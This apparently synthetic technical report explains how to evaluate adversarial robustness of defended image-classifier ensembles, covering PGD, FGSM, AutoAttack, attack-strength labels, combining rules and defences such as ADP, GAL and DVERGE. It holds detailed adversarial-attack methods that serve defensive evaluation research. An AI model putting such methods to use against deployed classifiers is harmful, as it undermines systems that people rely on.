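# Measuring how defended ensembles hold up under medium and high-strength white-box attacks

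## White-box attacks, ensembles and robust accuracy

An ensemble is a set of neural networks, called its members, with a fixed rule for combining their outputs into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles mainly because several networks together often predict more accurately than one. Researchers in machine-learning security also use them to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They reason that if the members have different weaknesses, no single small alteration should mislead all of them.

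It is hard to test whether such a defence works. A tester attacks the ensemble and counts the inputs it still classifies correctly, but the count depends on the attack as well as the ensemble, and a poorly designed attack makes a weak ensemble look strong. Single networks pose the same problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complained that most proposed defences soon turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. No standard defines a "medium" or "high-strength" attack. A robustness figure means little unless its author also states how much the attacker could change the input, how hard the attacker searched, and whether the attack suited the defence.

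### Classifiers, pixels and small changes

Most of the measurements concern image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x and computes a score for each possible class k. These scores are the logits, z(k), and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

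Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class y. An adversarial example is an input x′ close to x that the classifier assigns to a different class. Defining "close" requires a measure of distance and a limit on it, called the perturbation budget, ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the measures in common use. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They conceded that neither matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

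By convention, pixel values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of that range. Multiplying an L∞ budget by 255 converts it into brightness levels, so ε = 0.01 is 2.55 levels, ε = 0.03 is 7.65, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314) is exactly 8. A pixel at level 128 can move within 120–136 under a budget of 8/255, or within 126–130 under 0.01 if the attacker has to end on a whole level. In a colour image, the limit applies to the red, green and blue values separately.

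A budget of 0.03 is much stricter for L2 distance than for L∞ distance. An image from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset common in this research, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 0.03 produces an L2 distance of about 1.66 but an L∞ distance of only 0.03.

### Why the tester should have full access

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access to an ensemble covers every member's weights and gradients, the rule that combines the members' outputs, and the defence used in their training.

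Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker, even though few real attackers may have that much access and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. A defender may still keep something like a key secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that it is easy to replace and hard to extract. A white-box attacker can also do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a defence that withstands all white-box attacks withstands all black-box attacks too, but the converse does not hold.

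Hiding a network's weights also protects it less than one might expect, because an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another trained separately. An attacker can train a substitute network, craft examples against it, and use them on the hidden one. Researchers call this effect transfer, and ensemble defences are designed to suppress it among their own members.

### Searching for the harmful change

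The attacker looks for the input within the budget that maximizes a loss function L, which measures how badly the network does. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), which grows as the probability of the true class y falls. White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens.

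The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L∞ form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) )

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.)

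Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40), with true class A, a budget of ε = 0.03 and a step size of α = 0.02. Let the classifier's logit for A exceed its logit for B by

m = 10x₁ − 6x₂ − 2.2

At the start m = 0.4, so the classifier predicts A. The gradient of the loss is about (−4.0, 2.4), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss. The signs are (−1, +1), and the first step leads to (0.48, 0.42). Both pixels are within 0.03 of their starting values, so the projection does not change them. Now m = 0.08 and the classifier still predicts A. A tester who stopped here would count the defence as successful. The next step leads to (0.46, 0.44), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to (0.47, 0.43), where m = −0.08 and the classifier predicts B.

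The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε. In the two-pixel case, that step would have reached (0.47, 0.43), because the classifier is linear and the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere. In a deep network the signs vary across the input space, so one long step can fail to find an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was never meant to be a strong test.

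The example also shows why such small changes do so much damage. The attack lowered m by ε × (10 + 6), which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With 3,072 numbers instead of two, that sum has 3,072 terms, so changes too small to matter in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the logits. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general this way.

An attacker can also maximize a different loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, so it is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one. In the two-pixel case it is simply −m. This loss avoids a practical problem with cross-entropy that Croce and Hein (2020) describe in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network gives the true class a probability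 very near 1, the computer may round the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

### Training against the attack

The same search can serve the defender. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change δ that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the result. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

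In *MORA*, a study of attacks on ensembles, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) write that this robustness requires extra computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They present ensemble defences as an attempt to avoid both problems.

### Three ways to combine the members

An ensemble of M members needs a combining rule. Write zₘ(k) for the logit that member m gives to class k, and pₘ(k) for the probability. Yu and colleagues compare three rules, each of which predicts the class with the highest combined score s(k):

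- averaged probabilities, often called the softmax rule: s(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)
- votes: s(k) = (1/M) × the number of members whose top class is k
- summed logits: s(k) = (1/M) Σₘ zₘ(k)

Dividing by M doesn't change any prediction. The combination rule matters to the attacker because PGD has to follow the gradient through it. A vote count stays constant when the input changes slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced each vote with a very steep softmax when they attacked voting ensembles.

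It is tempting to suppose that an attacker has to mislead most of the members, but under two of these rules a minority can be enough. Imagine eight members and ten classes. Five members give the true class a probability of 0.4 and spread the other 0.6 evenly, about 0.067 to each wrong class, so all five are right. The remaining three put 0.99 on one and the same wrong class and about 0.001 on the true one. The averages are

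- true class: (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.001) / 8 ≈ 0.25
- wrong class: (5 × 0.067 + 3 × 0.99) / 8 ≈ 0.41

and the ensemble predicts the wrong class although five of its eight members are correct. Voting would have given the right answer, five to three. Summed logits would not. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so each of the five correct members contributes about 1.8 in favour of the true class, 9.0 in all, while each of the other three contributes about 6.8 against it, 20.4 in all.

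Yu and colleagues found the same thing in trained ensembles of eight members. An attacker could succeed by misleading three members when the ensemble averaged probabilities and two when it summed logits, but had to mislead at least half when the members voted. Voting was still less robust than the other two rules for most of the defences they attacked. The number of members an attacker must mislead is a poor guide to robustness by itself, because it doesn't account for how easily each member is misled.

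### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no change within the budget can turn into an error. For n test inputs and a classifier C,

R(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 if C(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within ε of xᵢ, otherwise 0 ]

An image that the classifier gets wrong without any help scores 0, since leaving it alone is also within the budget. The difficulty is in the words "for every x′". Even if pixels may only take whole levels, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images. Nobody can try them all. The tester instead runs an attack, which returns one candidate A(xᵢ) for each input, and reports

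R_A(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 if C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ, otherwise 0 ]

If the classifier gets the candidate wrong, anyone can confirm the error by running the network and measuring the distance, and no later result can undo it. If the classifier gets the candidate right, the tester has learned about only one point among 10³⁷⁸⁰, and a better search may still find an error nearby, as the second PGD step did above. Since an attack can miss errors but every error it finds is real, each term of R_A is at least as large as the matching term of R, and the measured value is an upper bound on the true one.

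If an attack leaves 400 of 1,000 test images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy on those images is at most 40% and could be as low as zero. The search gap is the measured robust accuracy minus the true value. It is never negative for a deterministic classifier on a fixed set of images, though a fresh sample of images would shift both values by chance. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no harmful change exists, and Carlini and colleagues describe such proofs as often intractable even for networks of modest size.

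Almost all of a defense's measured robustness can be due to weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Their attacks looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, rather than staying within a fixed budget, so the result does not give robust accuracy at a single ε. Even so, the earlier 0.5% seems to reflect only how weak the earlier attacks were.

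### Two uses of "ensemble" that mislead

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training a single network. The method adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. Those other networks have fixed weights and are not used for prediction. A network trained against its own one-step attacks can reach a low loss by distorting its gradients, so that the attack fails but the harmful inputs remain. Examples from fixed networks do not depend on the weights being trained, so distorting the gradients does not weaken them. Tramèr and colleagues aimed mainly to defend against black-box attackers, and their results provide no evidence about combining the predictions of several networks.

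An "ensemble of attacks", by contrast, is a testing tool, and the model under test may well be a single network. Croce and Hein use the phrase for AutoAttack, their widely used set of four attacks, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses it for sets assembled by a program. "Attack suite" is the clearer name. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring several attacks input by input, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each cause errors on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under the suite.

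## What makes an attack stronger

Researchers often call an attack stronger for at least three different reasons. It may have a larger perturbation budget, search harder within the same budget, or fit the defence better. A larger budget makes the ensemble's task harder, so its true robust accuracy may fall. A harder search or a better fit doesn't change the true robust accuracy, but it may bring the measured value closer to it.

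### Budget, effort and fit

Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, call ε the "attack strength" and test seven values of it, from 0.01 to 0.07, on ensembles whose members they trained to have dissimilar gradients. They also call PGD and two other iterative attacks "stronger" than the one-step FGSM, and an attacker who knows the ensemble's weights "stronger" than one who does not.

Other papers divide along the same lines. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) uses "perturbation strength" for budgets between 2/255 and 10/255. *ROSA* (2019), which studies networks that pick out the most prominent object in an image, also equates strength with ε. It recommends a value of about 20 for an attack that is strong but hard to see. This probably means 20 brightness levels out of 255, which would be 2.5 times the 8 levels common on CIFAR-10. *Defense Through Diverse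 Directions* (2020) instead ranks attack algorithms, with PGD as the strongest for the L∞ norm. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), an early study of ensembles of weak defences, the stronger of two white-box attackers is the one who adapts the attack to the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues use "very strong" to describe white-box access itself. This report doesn't use the term that way, because every attacker it considers has white-box access. "Budget" is also ambiguous. Croce and Hein use it to mean the number of iterations an attack may run.

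None of these papers defines "medium" or "high" strength. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) comes closest with a "high-strength" attack but gives no threshold for the term. The labels below are therefore only working labels for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | ε below 0.01 | ε from 0.01 to just under 0.03 | ε of 0.03 or more, including 8/255 |
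| Search effort | one step (FGSM) | one gradient attack, up to about 500 iterations | several losses or target classes, more than 500 iterations |
| Fit | examples made on a different model | a general attack using the whole ensemble's gradient | an attack designed for this defence |

The budget thresholds are based on the results of Yu and colleagues, who attacked twelve ensembles under three combining rules. Some ensembles still classified more than half of the images correctly at ε = 0.01, but all fell below 5% accuracy against the strongest attack at 0.03. A budget of 0.03 is also close to the 8/255 that Croce and Hein used for most of their CIFAR-10 models. They used 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, and 0.3 for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, so the numbers in the first row do not apply to other kinds of images.

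An attack needs separate labels for budget and effort. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which introduced the ensemble defence ADP, includes FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.04. The attack at ε = 0.04 has a high budget but uses the least effort possible, so a reader who saw it described only as "high-strength" would probably expect a much more demanding attack.

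### What must fall as strength rises

Enlarging the budget cannot increase true robust accuracy. Every image within 0.01 of the original is also within 0.03 of it, so a harmful change that is available at the smaller budget remains available at the larger one. For two budgets in the same norm, on the same test images and a deterministic classifier,

if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then R(ε₂) ≤ R(ε₁).

Measured accuracy can break this rule by rising with the budget when the tester runs a separate attack at each budget. Suppose the classifier is wrong only for changes between 0.008 and 0.015 in the direction FGSM takes. FGSM with ε = 0.01 finds an error, but FGSM with ε = 0.03 overshoots that range and misses it. The tester can correct the curve by also counting every error found at a small budget at the larger ones, where it is still valid.

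There is a similar rule for effort, and this one does concern measured accuracy. Let F(T) be the set of test images for which the attack has found an error at any point in its first T iterations. Running one more iteration can add images to this set but cannot remove any, so the measured value

R_A(T) = 1 − |F(T)| / n

cannot rise with T. The same holds for another restart, another target class or another attack in the suite, so long as the tester keeps the earlier successes. It does not hold for a fresh run with a higher iteration limit. Many attacks plan their step sizes around the total number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 may follow a different path from a run of 100 right from the start.

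Neither rule covers a switch from one attack to another. The results of Yu and colleagues include a clear case, on a three-member ensemble defended with DVERGE, which trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others. The ensemble averaged its members' probabilities. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that it still classified correctly:

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
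|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 iterations | 44.49 | 10.16 | 1.43 |
| AutoAttack, up to 4,900 iterations | 30.58 | 6.33 | 1.59 |

The values in each row fall as the budget grows. AutoAttack is much stronger than PGD at 0.01 but slightly weaker at 0.03, even though it uses almost ten times as many iterations by Yu and colleagues' count. The difference at 0.03 is about 16 images out of 10,000, or 0.16 points, which is small but larger than the 0.05-point variation between repeated runs.

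This contradicts neither rule, because AutoAttack is not a continuation of that PGD run. PGD started from five random points, whereas the cross-entropy part of AutoAttack starts only once, which may be why AutoAttack missed a few images. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks would give a robust accuracy of at most 1.43%. That is still too high, because the attack that Yu and colleagues designed for ensembles reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. Both figures at ε = 0.03 are therefore entirely search gap.

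### The levers of search effort

A tester can strengthen an attack in several ways, some of which need no extra computation. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of each change at ε = 0.01 by starting from ordinary PGD, with five restarts of 100 iterations, and adding the changes one after another. They tested three-, five- and eight-member versions of four defences, each with three combining rules, for a total of 36 cases.

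An attack first needs enough steps to reach the edge of the budget. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses 20 steps of 1/255, which can move a pixel by up to 20 levels when the budget allows only 8, so the attack has steps left to change direction. Beyond that, extra steps help much less if the step size stays fixed. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and found that the loss tended to level off too low at every size. They call it "misleading" to judge an attack by its number of iterations.

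Large steps explore the permitted range quickly but overshoot small harmful regions, while small steps settle into the nearest region. An attack can therefore start with large steps and shrink them. When Yu and colleagues replaced a fixed step of ε/4 with one that shrinks smoothly from 2ε towards zero, measured accuracy fell in all 36 cases. The largest drop, from 50.68% to 31.37% with no extra iterations, was on an eight-member ensemble with summed logits, defended with GAL, which trains the members to have gradients that point in different directions.

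Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, is less dependable. It lowered measured accuracy in at least 34 of the 36 cases but raised it from 4.39% to 10.01% on the three-member GAL ensemble with summed logits. If a change that usually strengthens an attack weakens it against a particular model, a tester who doesn't keep the successful attacks from the earlier run will report a higher robust accuracy than before.

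Restarts repeat the attack from different random points within the budget. If one run finds an error on a given image with probability q, then r independent runs find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r.

Five runs raise the chance of success from 20% to 67% when q = 0.2, but only from 1% to about 5% when q = 0.01. Restarts therefore help on images where a single run already has a fair chance, and do little where the gradient is misleading almost everywhere.

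The choice of loss can matter more than the method of climbing it. Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 models. With the best-performing version of standard PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the Carlini-Wagner loss. It was 50.47% under a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z(y) − max over k ≠ y of z(k) ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

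Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, as in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The denominator makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. If the true class has logit 2 and the others have 1 and 0, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the predictions don't change and DLR is still −100/200 = −0.5. But the cross-entropy gradient then contains a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic.

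Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, so PGD achieved very little. When they divided the logits by factors of up to 1,000, which changes no prediction, the same attack gave a much more accurate result.

A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack only lowers the score of the true class. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so nine targeted runs cover them all, while an untargeted attack may keep pushing toward the same unpromising one. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, using the DLR loss in both. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.48 points. Part of this advantage may come from the extra compute used by nine runs rather than five.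 On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

The easiest way to strengthen an attack is to keep any success that occurs along the way. Some implementations of PGD check only the last image of each run, and a later step can undo an error that an earlier one caused. When Yu and colleagues made the attack stop at its first success, it used less computation, and measured accuracy fell in all 36 cases, as the second rule requires, by as much as 5.65 points. Their main comparison seems to have used PGD without early stopping, since its figures match those of PGD with momentum but without early stopping in 35 of 36 cases. If the same settings applied at ε = 0.03, the PGD attack beat AutoAttack there without counting every error it found.

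### Counting passes instead of steps

One step can take much more computation in some attacks than in others. One PGD iteration needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Attacks that use only the model's outputs need no backward passes, but may need many forward passes per step. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* includes a test with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the input. Its 100 iterations draw 256 samples each, which takes at least 25,600 forward passes per image. A PGD attack with the same number of iterations makes only 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

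Randomized models also increase the computation needed for each attack step. Their output changes from run to run, so the attacker averages several gradients before each step. Croce and Hein used 20 gradients per step, so 100 steps required as many gradient computations as 2,000 steps on a deterministic model.

Each pass through an ensemble of M members requires M passes through individual networks. The 500 PGD iterations above require 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward member passes when M = 3, and 4,000 of each when M = 8. If a tester attacks both ensembles with the same total computation, the eight-member one faces only three eighths as many iterations as the three-member one, and may look more robust for that reason alone. It is safer to use the same number of passes through the whole ensemble for both and to report the member passes separately as a measure of computation.

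The running times Yu and colleagues measured on the CIFAR-10 test set grew faster than the number of ensemble members, M. Their own attack, limited to 500 iterations per image, took 2.0 minutes on a three-member ADP ensemble and 6.5 minutes on an eight-member one. For DVERGE the time rose from 12.3 to 61.9 minutes, and for GAL from 2.6 to 37.6. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so it uses few iterations on vulnerable images and all 500 on resistant ones. The computation used under the same limit therefore depends on the model.

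Computing time has also limited which attacks researchers tried. *ATHENA* (2020) combines many weakly defended networks by vote, and its white-box test on CIFAR-100 used a 22-member ensemble. The attack built each adversarial image by adding changes aimed at individual members. To finish in a reasonable time, it used FGSM with ε = 0.01 for those changes, and the test used 500 adversarial examples. A thorough search would have been slow against such a large ensemble, so the larger defence received a weaker test.

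### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a tester would not have to choose settings for each new defence. It scores four attacks image by image, as a suite:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It makes one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine such runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
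- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by approximating the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat. An image counts as broken if that change fits within ε. FAB also runs for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, so useless gradients do not stop it. It makes 5,000 queries.

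These settings add up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 forward-only queries per image. Yu and colleagues list AutoAttack at 4,900 iterations without explaining the count, so the comparison of effort in their results is only approximate. On an eight-member ensemble, the settings require at least 15,200 forward and backward passes through individual members, plus 40,000 forward passes for Square Attack.

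The step-size rule of APGD starts with a step of 2ε and reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the gaps between them shrink from 22 to 6. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

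At least 17 of the first 22 iterations must increase the loss for APGD to keep its step size. After each halving, APGD continues from the best point it has found. The step starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. If APGD halves the step at all eight checkpoints, the final size is 2ε/256, less than 1% of the budget, so the last moves are fine adjustments around the best point. APGD also uses momentum, giving a weight of 0.75 to the new step and 0.25 to the previous movement.

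A longer run extends the exploratory phase, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 models. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the models where it did worse had misleading gradients, and on those the largest fixed step, 2ε, worked best.

They then ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic and 9 randomized models from recent defence papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, the measured accuracy was lower than the published figure. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little, but sampling cannot plausibly explain a gap of 30 points. All nine randomized models also scored below their published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

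Four CIFAR-10 networks from the list show how the parts work together: those of Mądry and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). The budget was 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao's network, and the numbers are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
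|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Qin | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On Mądry's adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy, and the published value was about 3 points too high. On Pang's network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% under the same algorithm with the targeted DLR loss. On Xiao's network, FAB failed completely and the gradient-free Square Attack did best, but the four attacks together found errors that Square Attack missed. Relying on any one of these attacks would have given a badly wrong result for some model, although APGD with the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

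Qin's network is the only exception to the general fall. Its published value was 0.03 points below AutoAttack's and came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 iterations per image. That attack was very slightly stronger than AutoAttack but took many times the computation. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack is still a general attack, medium in fit, and general attacks can badly overstate the robustness of ensembles in particular.

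### Testing practice since 2024

AutoAttack became the usual reference point. RobustBench, a public benchmark that Croce, Hein and others launched in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget for each dataset. Papers commonly report AutoAttack results alongside those from simpler attacks. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* is typical. Its CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255 include 20-step PGD, the same attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, Square Attack with 5,000 queries, and AutoAttack. The 20-step results are quick to compute and easy to compare with older papers, but they add no information about a model's true robust accuracy once AutoAttack has produced a lower figure on the same images.

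The benchmark's fixed test does not suit every defence. Wang took adversarially trained models from RobustBench and replaced the last stage of each with one that classifies by distance. The new stage's abrupt decisions disrupt the gradient, so Wang ran APGD on smoother stand-ins for the model and tried the resulting images on the real one. Wang also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, as a check, and re-tested the original models under the same settings instead of copying their published scores. The final figure is the minimum accuracy across the attacks. Taken literally, that is a looser standard than scoring image by image. For Xiao's network in the table above, the minimum is 20.44% and the image-by-image figure is 18.50%.

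Even with modern hardware, testers economize. Wang used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, five per class, and cited the high cost of generating adversarial examples. Alam and colleagues used 1,000 test images for their ensembles. Cutting images and cutting steps have quite different consequences. A smaller random sample makes the estimate noisier but does not push it in either direction. The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n images is

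√( p(1 − p) / n ),

which at p = 0.5 is about 0.5 points for 10,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 1.6 for 1,000. Cutting steps, restarts or target classes, by contrast, can only push the measured value up, and no formula gives the size of the error. A tester short of computation therefore does better to attack fewer images thoroughly than to attack all of them with a shortened search.

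## How ensembles are defended and how their authors tested them

If all the members of an ensemble share a weakness, an attacker has to find it only once. ADP, GAL, PARL, TRS and DVERGE therefore train the members together to fail in different ways. Depending on the method, the members learn to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes, their gradients, or the features they rely on.

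### Why members should fail differently

The argument for defended ensembles has three steps. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on the same data. Training can reduce this transfer without making the members much less accurate. And an ensemble whose members rarely share adversarial examples is hard to fool.

There is good evidence that adversarial examples transfer. *TRS* (2021), which introduced the defence of that name, includes a test in which the attacker crafts examples on some undefended ensembles and tries them on another. The target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 10.0% at ε = 0.01 and to 0.1% at ε = 0.02, although the attacker never used its gradients.

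More varied models seem to have more varied weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different alterations of one image it takes to mislead a given share of a set of models. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, it took substantially more alterations to mislead a set with varied architectures and training than sets with less variety. When they trained 20 of the varied models on labels from a single teacher network, fewer alterations were enough, although each model by itself was about as easy to attack as before. But each model in these sets makes its own prediction, so the experiments didn't measure how robust the models would be as an ensemble.

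The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a white-box attacker can search directly for a change that fools the combined output, without needing an example made for one member to transfer to the rest. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if two members average their probabilities and both classify the original image correctly, any change that fools the ensemble must fool at least one of them. Giving the members different weaknesses is not enough, because a change that fools only one member can still fool the ensemble if that member is confidently wrong and the other is less confidently right.

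### ADP: different guesses about the wrong classes

ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, acts on the members' probabilities. All members should agree on the true class y but disagree about which wrong class comes next. For each member m, take the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale them to a vector vₘ of length one. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The training loss for one image is

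Σₘ −log pₘ(y) − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(VᵀV)

where p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The determinant measures how far apart the vectors point. With two members at an angle φ it equals 1 − cos²φ, so it is 0 if they favour the same wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they favour entirely different ones.

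The determinant term can't work alone because it depends only on the directions of the vectors. The members could satisfy it while giving the wrong classes almost no probability, and training with cross-entropy encourages this. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With three members and ten classes, the optimum gives each member its own three of the nine wrong classes. The designers set α = 2, and their formula for the optimum then gives a probability of about 0.59 for the true class and 0.14 for each of a member's three wrong classes.

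This arrangement makes it less likely that every member gives a high score to the same wrong class. However, the loss only constrains the outputs on the training images, not how quickly those outputs change when an attacker alters the image.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* reports white-box tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main CIFAR-10 ensemble had three small, standard ResNet-20 networks. Under 10-step PGD, ADP raised its accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at ε = 0.02. With five members, the gain at ε = 0.01 was much smaller (37.4% to 44.2%), mainly because the undefended ensemble did better. On CIFAR-100, ADP raised the three-member ensemble's accuracy from 11.7% to 18.3% at ε = 0.01.

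### GAL and PARL: gradients that point apart

An attacker follows gradients, so a defender might try to make the members' gradients disagree. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, proposed the gradient alignment loss, GAL. Let gₐ be the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the input. Then

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a < b

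The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. GAL is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, and training adds half of it to the members' average cross-entropy. Kariyappa and Qureshi also replaced the ReLU activation with one whose slope is never zero, because ReLU leaves many zeros in the gradients and makes GAL hard to minimize.

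The more members an ensemble has, the less their gradients can separate. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but among N gradients the largest cosine between any two cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1). With five members, the limit is −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees. Bui and colleagues also object that the method is hard to extend beyond two members.

Perpendicular gradients also slow an attacker without stopping the attack. Suppose N members have perpendicular gradients of equal length. An attacker who moves along their sum raises every member's loss simultaneously, at 1/√N of the rate of an attack on that member alone over the same L2 distance. For five members, that is about 45%. This calculation holds only close to the original image, where the gradients have not yet changed.

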